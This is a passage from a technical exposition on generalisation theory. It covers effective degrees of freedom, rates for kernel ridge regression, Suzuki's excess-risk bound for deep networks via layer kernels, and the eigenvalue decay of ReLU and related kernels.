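| Eigenvalues | N(0.01) | N(0.0001) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.1 | 9.1 | 10.0 | at most 10 |
| 1,000 of 0.001 | 91 | 909 | at most 1,000 |
| j⁻² | 15 | 157 | λ^(−1/2) |
| e^(−j) | 4.1 | 8.7 | log(1/λ) |

The first two rows are the data sets from the earlier sections whose inputs all had length 1.

Caponnetto and De Vito's original bound for polynomial decay was Dβ/(β − 1) · λ^(−1/β). Sutherland (2017), in *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)*, showed that it is wrong for small D and supplied the constant above. For D = 0.1, β = 2 and λ = 0.001, the original bound is 6.3, but the true count is 15.2. The original dependence on λ was correct, so Caponnetto and De Vito's learning rates still hold.

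A cruder argument avoids the integral. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Eigenvalue Decay Implies Polynomial-Time Learnability for Neural Networks*, count the first k eigenvalues in full and replace each later term by μⱼ/λ, which gives

N(λ) ≤ k + (1/λ) Σ_{j>k} μⱼ.

This bound holds for every k, whatever the first k eigenvalues are, so only the tail has to decay. For eigenvalues j⁻² and λ = 0.01, taking k = 10 gives a bound of 20. Goel and Klivans's stated result for polynomial decay would give 12, which is below the true count of 15. Their proof omits the tail's contribution, which is about as large as k, so the leading term should be twice as large. This correction does not change the growth rate either.

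### The link to the critical radius

The local complexity of the kernel's unit ball had the bound φ(r) = √((2/n) Σⱼ min(r², μⱼ)). Each term of N is within a factor of two of the corresponding term here. For any t > 0,

½ min(1, μ/t) ≤ μ/(μ + t) ≤ min(1, μ/t),

because μ + t is at least the larger of μ and t, and at most twice the larger. Adding over the eigenvalues and multiplying by t gives

t N(t) ≤ Σⱼ min(t, μⱼ) ≤ 2t N(t).

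Now set t = r*². By definition φ(r*) = r*², so t² = (2/n) Σⱼ min(t, μⱼ). Substituting the two inequalities and dividing by t gives

2N(r*²)/n ≤ r*² ≤ 4N(r*²)/n.

So the squared critical radius r*² is between two and four times the number of effective degrees of freedom divided by the number of examples, n. With μⱼ = j⁻² and n = 10,000, r*² was 0.0054. There are about 21 effective degrees of freedom at that threshold, so the bounds are 0.0042 and 0.0084. With a million examples there are about 99, and the earlier value of r*², 0.00025, lies between the bounds of 0.00020 and 0.00040.

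Bartlett and colleagues also quote a lower bound of the same form, so φ is tight up to an unspecified constant when r² and the largest eigenvalue are both at least 1/n. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (2020) uses the corresponding fact for sample eigenvalues. For a kernel ball, then, local Rademacher complexity and effective degrees of freedom contain the same information.

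Bartlett and colleagues also give a version that requires no fixed-point equation. Up to a constant, their bound on the squared radius is the smallest value, over all h from 0 to n, of

h/n + √((1/n) Σ_{j>h} μⱼ),

where the μⱼ are now sample eigenvalues. The first h directions cost 1/n each, and the others contribute only through the sum of their eigenvalues. Taking h = 0 gives the slow rate 1/√n. If the sample eigenvalues equal j⁻² and n = 10,000, the best h is 13, the same as the plain count above r*². Exponential decay gives a bound of order log n/n.

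The complexity bound also depends on the norm of the weights. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) states the bound for a ball of any radius B, which amounts to multiplying each eigenvalue by B², so the relevant count becomes N(r²/B²). In the j⁻² example, increasing B from 1 to 10 multiplies the global bound by 10 but r*² by only about 4.6.

### The rate for kernel ridge regression

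Suppose the true regression function f₀ is linear in the kernel's features, with a weight vector w₀ of length at most 1, and the labels have noise variance v. We first ignore the difference between the sample and true covariances. Ridge regression then makes two errors.

The first comes from shrinkage. Along direction j, the method shrinks the true coefficient w₀ⱼ by a fraction λ/(μⱼ + λ), which adds μⱼw₀ⱼ²λ²/(μⱼ + λ)² to the excess risk. Since μⱼλ ≤ (μⱼ + λ)²/4, that contribution is at most λw₀ⱼ²/4, and the total over all directions is at most λ/4.

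The second comes from noise in the labels. Without shrinkage, each direction would add v/n. Shrinkage multiplies this by the square of μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ), so the total is at most vN(λ)/n.

For μⱼ = j⁻², n = 10,000 and v = 0.25, the bounds are:

| λ | N(λ) | Shrinkage error | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| 0.0029 | 29 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| 0.0001 | 157 | 0.00003 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |

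As λ increases, the bound on one error rises and the bound on the other falls. Choosing λ so that the two bounds are equal makes their sum at most twice the smallest possible sum, because at any other λ one of the bounds is larger.

To find the rate, drop the constants and solve λ = N(λ)/n with N(λ) = λ^(−1/β). This gives

λ = n^(−β/(β+1)),

and the excess risk has the same order. The exponent is close to ½ when β is close to 1, it is ⅔ at β = 2, and it approaches 1 for very fast decay. For β = 2 this matches the rate that the critical radius gave for the kernel's unit ball.

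Caponnetto and De Vito's theorem deals with the difference between the two covariance matrices. It adds some smaller terms and requires

n ≥ 2CκN(λ)/λ,

where κ is the largest squared length of a feature vector and C, after another correction by Sutherland, is 96 log²(6/δ) for failure probability δ. At the balance point N(λ)/λ is exactly n, so in the j⁻² example, where κ is at least 1.64, the condition fails for every n. Caponnetto and De Vito therefore choose a slightly larger λ, (log n/n)^(β/(β+1)), and obtain an excess risk of the same order. For δ = 0.05, Sutherland's version of the proof then guarantees the condition only when n exceeds e^11,000. The theorem establishes a rate in the limit and gives no usable number for a real data set.

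If f₀ is smoother, with its coefficients concentrated on the large eigenvalues, the shrinkage error falls faster than λ. Caponnetto and De Vito measure this smoothness with a parameter c between 1 and 2, where c = 1 is the case above. For c > 1 the rate is n^(−βc/(βc+1)), with no logarithmic factor. For example, it is n^(−4/5) when β = 2 and c = 2. They prove that no method can improve on this exponent for all distributions with the same β and c. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) obtains the same rates when very large errors in the labels are more common than the original theorem allows.

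In practice β, c and the noise variance are unknown, so one has to choose λ from data. One can do this by minimising Mallows's statistic. Mallows showed that, with at least four perpendicular predictors, this choice of λ gives a lower expected error than ordinary least squares. In *Empirical Effective Dimension and Optimal Rates for Regularized Least Squares Algorithm*, Caponnetto, Rosasco and colleagues base the choice on an estimate of N(λ). The count depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled examples can improve the estimate.

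### When the decay is not a fixed power

A single exponent β is a convenient assumption. *Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality* (2016) argues that there is no strong reason to expect exactly polynomial decay in complex data, and allows for eigenvalues that stay level for a while and then drop.

Such plateaus arise when the input dimension d is large. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pinsker Bound of Inner Product Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions*, study inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where the eigenvalues come in blocks. The block for polynomials of degree k contains about dᵏ/k! equal eigenvalues, each of order d^(−k). For a target in the kernel's function space, learning the linear block adds about d/n to the excess risk, while ignoring it adds at most about 1/d, so learning it is worthwhile only once n exceeds d². With d = 100, increasing n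 from 100 to 10,000 therefore leaves the best worst-case excess risk at order 0.01. The risk then falls to order 0.0001 as n increases to a million. A curve fitted to sample sizes within the plateau would predict this fall badly.

Takhanov bounds how slow the decay can be when we know only the region that contains the inputs. The bound depends on how well a j-dimensional subspace can approximate every feature vector from that region. If the worst approximation error falls like j^(−1/q), the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as j^(−(1+2/q)), up to a constant, for every distribution on the region. Takhanov calls q the effective dimension, although it is an exponent and not a count like N(λ). Putting β = 1 + 2/q into the ridge rate gives Takhanov's bound on the excess risk, n^(−(2+q)/(2+2q)), apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

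For inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, q is 2d − 2 for the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks, which describes very wide networks trained close to their initial weights. For images with 784 pixels, q is 1,566 and β is only 1.0013, so the guaranteed rate is hardly better than 1/√n. The rate is faster only if the images occupy a much smaller region than the whole sphere, or if the kernel is smoother, such as a Gaussian kernel above a certain width, for which q is zero.

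### Counting from too few examples

The sample covariance of n activation vectors has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so the estimated count cannot exceed n, even when the true count is larger. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and its true eigenvalues all equal 0.001. A sample of 100 vectors has 100 non-zero eigenvalues, scattered around 0.01. At λ = 0.001 the true count is 500, but the sample gives about 90.

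The trace formula is a concave function of the covariance matrix, so by Jensen's inequality the count estimated from a sample is, on average, at most the true count. An estimate from too few examples therefore tends to make the layer look simpler than it is, and a bound that uses the estimate look tighter than it should.

Sample eigenvalues give a much more accurate count at high thresholds. At λ = 0.1, the true count in this example is 9.9 and the sample gives about 9. Caponnetto and De Vito's condition, which compares n with N(λ)/λ, explains why the threshold matters. This ratio is 99 at λ = 0.1 and 500,000 at λ = 0.001. Bartlett and colleagues' data-dependent bound remains valid with sample eigenvalues because its fixed-point equation keeps the threshold high when n is small. In this example, φ gives a threshold of about 0.14. For a measured layer, a simple check is to double the number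 of examples at a fixed λ and see whether the count rises.

### Eigenvalue decay and compression

Goel and Klivans instead use the count to show that a computer can learn some classes of network in a reasonable time. They approximate the networks with a kernel ball whose squared radius B can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. This is a problem because standard Rademacher bounds require a number of examples that grows at least linearly with B. Earlier local bounds improved the dependence on n but not on B.

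Their method compresses the kernel predictor:

1. Fit kernel ridge regression with a small penalty, after adding a small constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.
2. Select about N log N training examples whose columns approximate the whole kernel matrix. This is called Nyström sampling, and N is the count at a threshold η of order ε³/B, where ε is the error allowed.
3. Express the predictor using only those examples, and round its coefficients.

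A short description determines the predictor, so a standard compression theorem bounds the predictor's generalisation gap. If the description has size k, the gap is at most about 2√(50k log(n/k)/n), ignoring the confidence term. The number of examples needed is of order B^(1/β)/ε^(2+3/β), up to logarithms, and of order log B/ε² for exponential decay. When β = 6, B = 10¹² contributes a factor of only 100.

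The decay needed for networks is extreme, though. For one hidden layer of h ReLU units feeding a ReLU output, Goel and Klivans assume eigenvalues of order j^(−h/ε). With ten units and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 100, so doubling j must shrink the eigenvalue by a factor of about 10³⁰. The constants are also large. With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and eigenvalues j⁻², η is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and the count is about 3,800. Even with a description length of only 3,800, bringing the gap below 0.1 would take nearly a billion examples. The result also applies only to the compressed kernel predictor, not to a network trained by gradient descent.

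### Other quantities with similar names

Statisticians define the degrees of freedom of any fitting method as

df = (1/v) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value at xᵢ, the inputs are fixed and v is the noise variance. This measures how far the fitted values follow the labels. If the fitted values are a fixed matrix S times the labels, df is the trace of S, as the course notes for the University of Michigan's *DATASCI 415* explain. For least squares this is the number of coefficients, and for ridge regression it is N(λ) with sample eigenvalues.

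It follows that if we drew new labels at the same inputs, the expected squared error would exceed the expected training error by exactly 2v·df/n. A network that reproduces every label has df = n, so with v = 0.25 the difference is 0.5. The definition covers networks, but calculating df requires knowing how the fit would change with different labels. Counting the coefficients in the final model isn't enough if the data determined which ones to include. Mallows found that choosing the subset of predictors with the best estimated error can raise the expected error to 165% of that of the full regression.

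The participation ratio, (Σⱼμⱼ)²/Σⱼμⱼ², is common in studies of neural representations. It equals the rank when all nonzero eigenvalues are equal and is smaller otherwise. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes the true ratio from the value usually computed from a sample covariance. In the layer with 1,000 equal eigenvalues, the true ratio is 1,000, but a sample of 100 gives about 91. The ratio alone does not give a risk bound, because it has no threshold and gives little weight to the tail. For eigenvalues μⱼ = j⁻², the true ratio is 2.5 at every sample size, while the number of eigenvalues above r*² rises from 21 to 99 as n goes from 10,000 to a million.

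Another version replaces the covariance with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. It counts the parameter directions in which the loss curves appreciably. *Beyond Least-Squares* (2019) uses such a count to prove risk bounds for regularised linear predictors with convex losses, including logistic loss, whose third derivatives satisfy a certain condition. For least squares, the count equals N(λ). These proofs don't apply to the Hessian of a trained network because the network's loss isn't convex in its weights.

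The Hessian count can also change when the network's function doesn't. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x computes f(x) = x both at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1. With squared loss, y = x and inputs of mean square 1, the non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second, so with λ = 4 the counts are 0.5 and 0.98. Rescaling also changes a layer's N(λ), but in the kernel bound the norm of the outgoing weights changes in the opposite direction and cancels the effect.

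Effective ranks describe regression that fits noisy labels exactly. With more features than examples, many weight vectors achieve this, and the usual choice is the shortest. Two ranks then describe the eigenvalues after the first k:

r_k = Σ_{j>k} μⱼ/μ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{j>k} μⱼ)²/Σ_{j>k} μⱼ².

If r_k is much larger than n, the tail acts like a ridge penalty of λ = (1/n) Σ_{j>k} μⱼ, and the noise adds about v(k/n + n/R_k) to the excess risk. Suppose ten eigenvalues equal 0.09, a million equal 10⁻⁷, n = 10,000 and v = 0.25. Then r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both a million, and with k = 10 the noise adds only about 0.003. The directions with small eigenvalues fit the noise in the training labels but have little effect on predictions at other inputs.

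N(λ) greatly overestimates the noise error here. At the implied penalty of 10⁻⁵, N(λ) is about 9,900, so vN(λ)/n is 0.25. The noise error depends instead on the sum of the squared factors (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))², which is about 108. *Optimal Rates for Vector-Valued Spectral Regularization Learning Algorithms* (2024) defines a count for each power of these factors and shows that under polynomial decay all the counts grow at the same rate.

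Rigorous versions of the effective-rank calculation bound the excess risk of the minimum-norm exact fit in linear regression, under assumptions on the features. They require r_k to exceed n while k/n stays small, which is nearly the opposite of what ridge regression needs. Eigenvalues μⱼ = j⁻² don't meet this requirement, because r_k is only about k, so k/n isn't small once r_k exceeds n. The generalisation gap also stays large, as it does for any exact fit to noisy labels.

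## Extending the count to a network with many layers

The kernel bounds so far apply to one set of features, fixed before training. A deep network has a set of features in every hidden layer, and training changes them all. Suzuki bounds the excess risk of the whole network using a separate count, N_l(λ_l), for each hidden layer l. *Fast generalization error bound of deep learning from a kernel perspective* (Suzuki, 2018) is the conference version of this analysis.

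The argument has four steps:

1. Describe the true regression function f₀ as a network that may have infinitely many units in each layer.
2. Use N_l(λ_l) to find how many units are enough to approximate each layer.
3. Bound the error from fitting the weights of the resulting finite network to n noisy examples.
4. Choose the widths so that the approximation error and the fitting error have the same order.

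### The true function as a stack of integrals

Suzuki assumes that y = f₀(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance v, that the inputs are bounded, and that f₀ is a network with L weight layers. A hidden layer of f₀ may contain a continuum of units. For example, a layer that detects edges in an image could have one unit for every angle, whereas an ordinary network can have units for only some angles.

Let F_l(x, w) be the input to the activation of unit w in hidden layer l, and let Q_l be a probability distribution over the units of that layer. The next layer computes

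F_{l+1}(x, u) = ∫ h_{l+1}(u, w) ρ(F_l(x, w)) dQ_l(w) + b_{l+1}(u).

The function h_{l+1} replaces the weight matrix, and b_{l+1} is a bias, a constant added for each unit. F₁ is linear in x apart from its bias, and F_L, which has a single unit, is f₀. If Q_l puts equal probability on m_l units, the integral is an average over them, and each entry of the weight matrix is the corresponding value of h_{l+1} divided by m_l. The main restriction is on the size of the weights, and requires the average of h_{l+1}(u, w)² over w to be at most B² for every unit u.

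The kernel of hidden layer l measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs:

k_l(x, x′) = ∫ ρ(F_l(x, w)) ρ(F_l(x′, w)) dQ_l(w).

For an ordinary layer, the kernel is the inner product of the two activation vectors divided by m_l. Its non-zero eigenvalues are therefore those of the layer covariance divided by m_l, and N_l(λ) is their effective degrees of freedom. Apart from the bias, every unit in layer l + 1 computes a function in the ball of radius B for this kernel, so the earlier results for kernel balls apply to each layer, although each kernel depends on all the layers below it.

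### How many units a layer needs

A finite network keeps m_l units and replaces the integral with a weighted sum. Suzuki takes the required number from Bach's work on kernel quadrature, which approximates integrals by such sums. If

m_l ≥ 5 N_l(λ_l) log(32 N_l(λ_l)/δ),

then some choice of m_l units approximates every function in the ball to within 2B√λ_l in L2 norm. Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that we can choose. A smaller δ requires slightly more units but allows a tighter limit on their weights.

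The proof draws units at random, favouring those whose activations are hard to reproduce from the other units, and shows that the draw succeeds with positive probability. The same m_l units work for every function in the ball, so the required width doesn't depend on the number of units in the next layer. The logarithm comes from drawing at random. Suppose a layer has N units and each is active on a different 1/N of the inputs. Omitting any unit ruins the approximation on its share of the inputs, and it takes about N log N independent draws to include all N.

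With eigenvalues j⁻² and δ = ½, the count at λ = 0.01 is 15 and the required width is about 520. At λ = 0.0001, the count is 157 and the required width is about 7,200. The argument requires only that suitable units exist, and training can still set every weight.

### Adding up the errors of the layers

Suzuki replaces the layers of f₀ with finite ones, one at a time, starting from the output. Replacing hidden layer l introduces an error of at most 2B√λ_l. The finite layers above it can enlarge this error, each by a factor of at most √c·B (its Lipschitz constant), where c = 4/(1 − δ). If g is the finished finite network, adding the contributions gives

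‖f₀ − g‖ ≤ A, where A = Σ_{l=1}^{L−1} 2B√λ_l · (√c·B)^{L−1−l}.

Because c is greater than 4, the factor per layer exceeds 2B, so this sum can grow exponentially with depth.

One step in Suzuki's proof needs a small correction. The step bounds the change in a layer's output by the largest change in any unit at the same input, but the approximation result bounds only each unit's average squared error over inputs. *Fast generalization error bound of deep learning without scale invariance* (Terada and Hirose, 2019) averages over the inputs before taking the maximum over units, which gives the same factor.

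### Why scale invariance matters

The random draw favours some units over others, so the weighted sum must multiply each unit's activation by a correction factor. ReLU is scale invariant, meaning that ρ(az) = aρ(z) for every a > 0, so Suzuki can move this factor inside the activation and absorb it into the unit's incoming weights. Rescaling adjacent layers this way keeps the Frobenius norm of every weight matrix below √c·B, whatever the widths. The factor can't be moved inside a hyperbolic tangent, since tanh(2) is 0.96 while 2 tanh(1) is 1.52.

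Without the rescaling, Suzuki's limit on each matrix norm and the corresponding term of A both gain a factor of √m_{l+1}. Suzuki therefore called scale invariance essential for tight bounds, and suggested that this could help explain why ReLU works well in practice.

Terada and Hirose showed that the extra factor comes from the choice of norm. They limit the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, instead of the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the length of the coefficient vector, 2B/√m_l, times the length of the vector of correction factors, which is of order √m_l, so the widths cancel without any rescaling. Their bound has essentially the same form as Suzuki's and covers any activation whose slope is at most 1, including the hyperbolic tangent. ReLU's scale invariance is therefore no reason to expect ReLU networks to learn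 at a faster rate.

### The excess-risk theorem

Let F be the class of networks with the chosen widths and with weights and biases within these limits, and let f̂ minimise the squared training loss over F. The number of weights, not counting biases, is

P = Σ_{l=0}^{L−1} m_l m_{l+1},

where m₀ is the input dimension and m_L = 1. Let M be an upper limit on the absolute output of every network in F. Up to a smaller confidence term, Suzuki's theorem states that with high probability

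E(f̂(X) − f₀(X))² ≤ C [A² + (v + M²)(P/n) log n],

where C is an unspecified constant. Here log n stands for a logarithm that also contains the weight norms and the depth.

A² is the approximation term. The rest is the estimation term, which is the error from fitting P weights to noisy data. The counts N_l(λ_l) enter only through the minimum widths, while the estimation term contains the actual number of weights, so doubling every hidden width roughly quadruples it in a deep network, even though f₀ and its eigenvalues stay the same.

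Localisation is what makes the estimation term proportional to P/n instead of √(P/n). Since f̂ has a training loss no higher than that of g, expanding the squares gives

‖f̂ − f₀‖ₙ² ≤ ‖g − f₀‖ₙ² + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(f̂(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)),

where ξᵢ is the noise in yᵢ and ‖·‖ₙ² is the average square over the training inputs. The last term measures how well f̂ − g matches the noise. A bound over the whole class would make it of order M√(vP/n), ignoring logarithms. Suzuki instead uses peeling, with shells centred on g. If f̂ is at distance r from g, the term is of order r√(vP/n), which is at most r²/4 plus a constant times vP/n. The r²/4 can move to the left-hand side, so only vP/n remains. With v = M = 1 and P/n = 0.01, the global argument gives an error of order 0.1 and the local one 0.01.

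This bounds the error on the training inputs. To extend the bound to new inputs, Suzuki applies Talagrand's inequality to the networks within distance r of g. Their local complexity has a bound φ(r) of order Mr√(P log n/n), so solving φ(r) = r² gives r*² of order M²P log n/n. The argument works even though the class F isn't convex, because the comparison is with f₀ itself and A² accounts for the distance between f₀ and the class.

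*Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLUᵏ Activation Function* (2025) also represents functions as integrals over units, for networks whose activation is a power of ReLU, but it bounds the estimation error with a global Rademacher complexity rather than a local one. Although the approximation error falls faster than one over the width, the bound on the excess risk shrinks only as 1/√n.

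### Choosing the widths

If the kernel of hidden layer l has only m*_l non-zero eigenvalues, then N_l(λ) never exceeds m*_l. Suzuki can therefore take λ_l to zero, which removes the approximation term, and uses the widths m*_l. The bound becomes

(v + M²) · (1/n) Σ_l m*_l m*_{l+1} · log n,

up to constants, so the excess risk is of order log n/n. With 20 inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, P is 310. Then P log n/n is 0.29 for n = 10,000 and 0.0043 for a million examples.

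For infinitely many eigenvalues, suppose every layer has μⱼ ≤ aj^(−β). Suzuki writes this as j^(−1/s), so β = 1/s. The count N_l(λ) is then of order λ^(−1/β), and so is the required width if we ignore logarithms. Between two hidden layers of this width there are λ^(−2/β) weights. Setting the approximation term equal to the estimation term gives

λ = λ^(−2/β)/n, so λ = n^(−β/(β+2)).

The excess risk has the same order, up to powers of log n, and the width is n^(1/(β+2)).

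With one hidden layer, the number of weights is only width × (input dimension + 1). The equation becomes λ = λ^(−1/β)/n, which gives a rate of n^(−β/(β+1)), the same as for kernel ridge regression.

| β | s | Deep rate | Rate with one hidden layer | Extra data to halve the deep bound | Extra data to halve the one-layer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 3/4 | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.57) | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |
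| 2 | 1/2 | n^(−0.50) | n^(−0.67) | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 1/4 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.80) | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |

The deep bound has a "fast rate", meaning faster than 1/√n, only if β exceeds 2, whereas the one-hidden-layer bound has one for every β above 1, the least decay the theory allows. At β = 4/3, the deep bound shrinks more slowly than an ordinary Rademacher bound for a class of fixed size.

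Without scale invariance, Suzuki's bound has an extra width factor, which would have slowed the deep rate to n^(−(β−1)/(β+1)). Terada and Hirose compare the two at β = 3, where the looser bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) and theirs as n^(−3/5).

### The cost of a matrix between two growing layers

In the theory, each hidden layer gets wider as n increases. In a network with one hidden layer, a new unit adds a fixed number of weights, one for each input and one for the output. In a deeper network, a new unit adds a weight for every unit in the adjacent hidden layers, which are growing too. If β = 2 and n = 10,000, and we ignore constants and logarithms, two adjacent hidden layers have ten units each and 100 weights between them, and the excess risk is of order 0.01. A network with one hidden layer has about 22 hidden units and an excess risk of order 0.002, apart from a factor that depends on the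 input dimension.

The theorem also gives better rates when the layers differ, provided the products m_l m_{l+1} in the sum are kept. Suzuki simplifies the sum by replacing each product with squares, so the layer with the slowest decay determines the rate. Suppose two hidden layers have β = 4/3 and β = 4. With the same λ for both, the matrix between them has λ^(−3/4) · λ^(−1/4) = λ^(−1) weights, so the rate is n^(−1/2), whereas the simplified bound gives n^(−0.4). If every second hidden layer has a fixed finite rank and the others have decay exponent β, the number of weights grows only in proportion to the width of those other layers. The rate is then n^(−β/(β+1)), the same as for one hidden layer.

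We can also interpret the difference between the deep and one-hidden-layer rates as the effect of having to learn the kernel. Apart from a constant, f₀ belongs to the ball of radius B for the kernel of the last hidden layer. If we knew that kernel, ridge regression would achieve n^(−β/(β+1)) without estimating any earlier layer. Suzuki does not prove a matching lower bound for the deep rate, so part of the difference may come from the proof.

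The decay exponent β depends on how the network represents the function, so a slower rate at the same β does not imply that deep networks learn a given problem more slowly. Some functions need exponentially many units in a network with one hidden layer but far fewer with two. The deep rate at β equals the one-hidden-layer rate at β/2, so depth improves the rate in this theory if it more than doubles β.

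### What the theorem assumes

Suzuki's theorem requires f₀ to have the integral form with the norm limit B in every layer. Even one hidden layer can approximate a very wide range of functions, but the necessary norm may be large. Suzuki leaves open how large the class of functions meeting this requirement is for a fixed B. The eigenvalues in the theorem are those of the layers of f₀, which nobody observes. Suzuki suggests estimating the counts from a trained network's activations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained layers have the same eigenvalues as the layers of f₀.

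The theorem also assumes that f̂ is an exact minimiser, although Suzuki notes that an approximate one would do. If the training loss of f̂ is ε above the minimum, the comparison between f̂ and g gains an extra ε, and the final bound increases by a constant multiple of ε. Jiao and colleagues allow for this in their own fast-rate result for deep networks, which bounds the excess risk of every network in the class simultaneously by twice its excess training loss plus a complexity term. In both versions, ε must be as small as the excess risk the bound is meant to guarantee, and we usually can't check this for a non-convex loss.

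A network with zero training loss is certain to be a minimiser, since no network can have a lower loss. But a network that fits every noisy label has ‖f̂ − f₀‖ₙ² close to v, the noise variance. Suzuki's proof also bounds this quantity, so the bound must be at least of order v whenever such a fit is possible. The theorem therefore can't explain good performance by networks that fit noisy labels exactly.

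Suzuki also analyses a Bayesian estimator that avoids minimisation. It starts from a uniform distribution over the permitted weights, updates this distribution using the data, and averages the predictions of the resulting networks. The excess risk has the same rate, but the average is itself hard to compute for a large network.

Finally, the width in the theorem depends on a decay exponent that is unknown in practice. One could compare several widths on held-out examples, but the widths in the theorem would still be unlike those of real networks. For β = 2 and a million examples, n^(1/(β+2)) is only 32, while the network from the first section has hidden layers of 500 units. That network has 647,000 weights, so with 10,000 examples P/n is about 65.

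Including the constants in the width condition makes the bound worse. Two hidden layers with eigenvalues j⁻² and λ = 0.01 need about 520 units each, and so about 270,000 weights connecting them. Reducing (P/n) log n to 0.01 would then require about 550 million examples, before including the factors C and v + M². For ordinary sample sizes, the theorem describes how the error scales but does not give a usable bound on it.

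### How fast the eigenvalues of multilayer kernels decay

Whether β exceeds 2 depends on the layers of f₀ and the distribution of the inputs. Exact results exist mainly for very wide networks with random weights and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In this setting, the kernel of the last hidden layer depends only on the angle between two inputs. This kernel, known as the random-feature kernel, has the form of Suzuki's layer kernel with random units.

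Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, found the decay for ReLU. In d dimensions, the eigenfunctions are polynomials on the sphere, and about k^(d−2) of them have degree k. For networks with at least two hidden layers, the eigenvalue for degree k is of order k^(−d−2). There are about k^(d−1) eigenfunctions up to degree k, so the j-th eigenvalue overall has degree of order j^(1/(d−1)). In the notation used here,

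β = (d + 2)/(d − 1).

β is above 2 only if d is less than 4. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a small image, β is 1.004 and the deep rate is about n^(−1/3).

Depth doesn't change the exponent. If t is one minus the cosine of the angle between two inputs, the kernel of one ReLU layer for small t is

κ(1 − t) = 1 − t + 0.30t^(3/2) + smaller terms.

The eigenvalue decay depends on the smallest power of t that isn't a whole number, here 3/2. Passing the result through a second ReLU layer gives 1 − t + 0.60t^(3/2), and each further layer adds another 0.30 to the coefficient of t^(3/2). The power stays the same, but the constant in front of the eigenvalues grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers.

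Bietti and Bach also tested these kernels on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, using ridge regression with 50,000 examples. The accuracy was 98.60% with one hidden layer and between 98.65% and 98.67% with two, three or four. These results agree with the prediction that depth has little effect on these kernels. The experiment doesn't test the exponent of 1.004, because the images are far from evenly spread over a sphere.

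The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel decay more slowly, with β = d/(d − 1), again at every depth. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives the corresponding exponent (p + 1)/p under assumptions that include a positive lower bound on the input density over some region.

The activation has more influence than the depth. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, consider activations that are smooth everywhere except possibly at zero. Let u be the order of the first derivative that jumps there, so that u is 1 for ReLU and 2 for CELU, a smoother variant. Apart from some special cases without biases, the random-feature kernel has

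β = (d + 2u)/(d − 1)

at every depth. For d = 784, β exceeds 2 only if u is above 391. If the activation is infinitely smooth but not a polynomial, as with GELU or the hyperbolic tangent with biases, the eigenvalues decay faster than any power. A polynomial activation gives finitely many non-zero eigenvalues, but the highest degree grows exponentially with depth.

Suzuki's bound depends on the input dimension d even when the eigenvalues decay faster than any power. Scetbon and Harchaoui (2020), in *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels*, write the kernel as a power series in the inner product of the two inputs. They show that if the coefficients fall geometrically, N(λ) is at most a constant times log(1/λ)^(d−1), which leads to a ridge-regression rate of log(n)^(d−1)/n. With d = 5 and n = 10,000, this expression is 0.72. Suzuki's bound for deep networks squares the count, and log(n)^(2(d−1))/n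 is about 5,200 for the same d and n.

Scetbon and Harchaoui also examine the effect of stacking layers. Composing the power series raises the coefficients, so the eigenvalues rise and the kernel ball contains more functions. For instance, squaring the exponential function changes the m-th coefficient from 1/m! to 2ᵐ/m!. Extra layers can enlarge the function class without slowing the learning rate, as long as the composed kernel remains in the same decay regime. Their estimates are less precise for polynomial decay. For a single layer of step activations, which output 0 or 1, they bound the degree-k eigenvalue by k^(−d/2), but Bietti and Bach show that the non-zero ones fall as k^(−d).

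These exponents don't determine β for a learned representation. Suppose f₀ depends on only three of 784 inputs, and those three are spread evenly over a sphere. The units in the first hidden layer of f₀ can have zero weights on the other inputs, and for randomly directed ReLU units β is 2.5 instead of 1.004. Kernels with random weights can't show this advantage, because their features don't adapt to f₀. Bietti and Bach likewise conclude that the kernel regime can't adequately explain the benefits of depth.

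### Later analyses

Suzuki's later work relaxes two parts of the original set-up. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) relaxes the width restriction by using a smaller network to bound the error of the original, larger one. *Generalization bound of globally optimal non-convex neural network training* relaxes the assumption of an exact minimiser by linking the generalisation bound to Langevin dynamics, an optimisation method that adds random noise to gradient descent.

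Other papers analyse a very wide network trained by gradient descent instead of the minimiser. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the trained network stays close to the predictor that gradient descent would produce with the infinite-width tangent kernel. Any excess-risk bound for the kernel predictor therefore also holds for the network, with an added term for the difference between the two. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) obtains optimal kernel rates for deep ReLU networks by a similar comparison. In both cases the initial weights fix the kernel, so the bounds need no term for learning it, but the features don't adapt to f₀.

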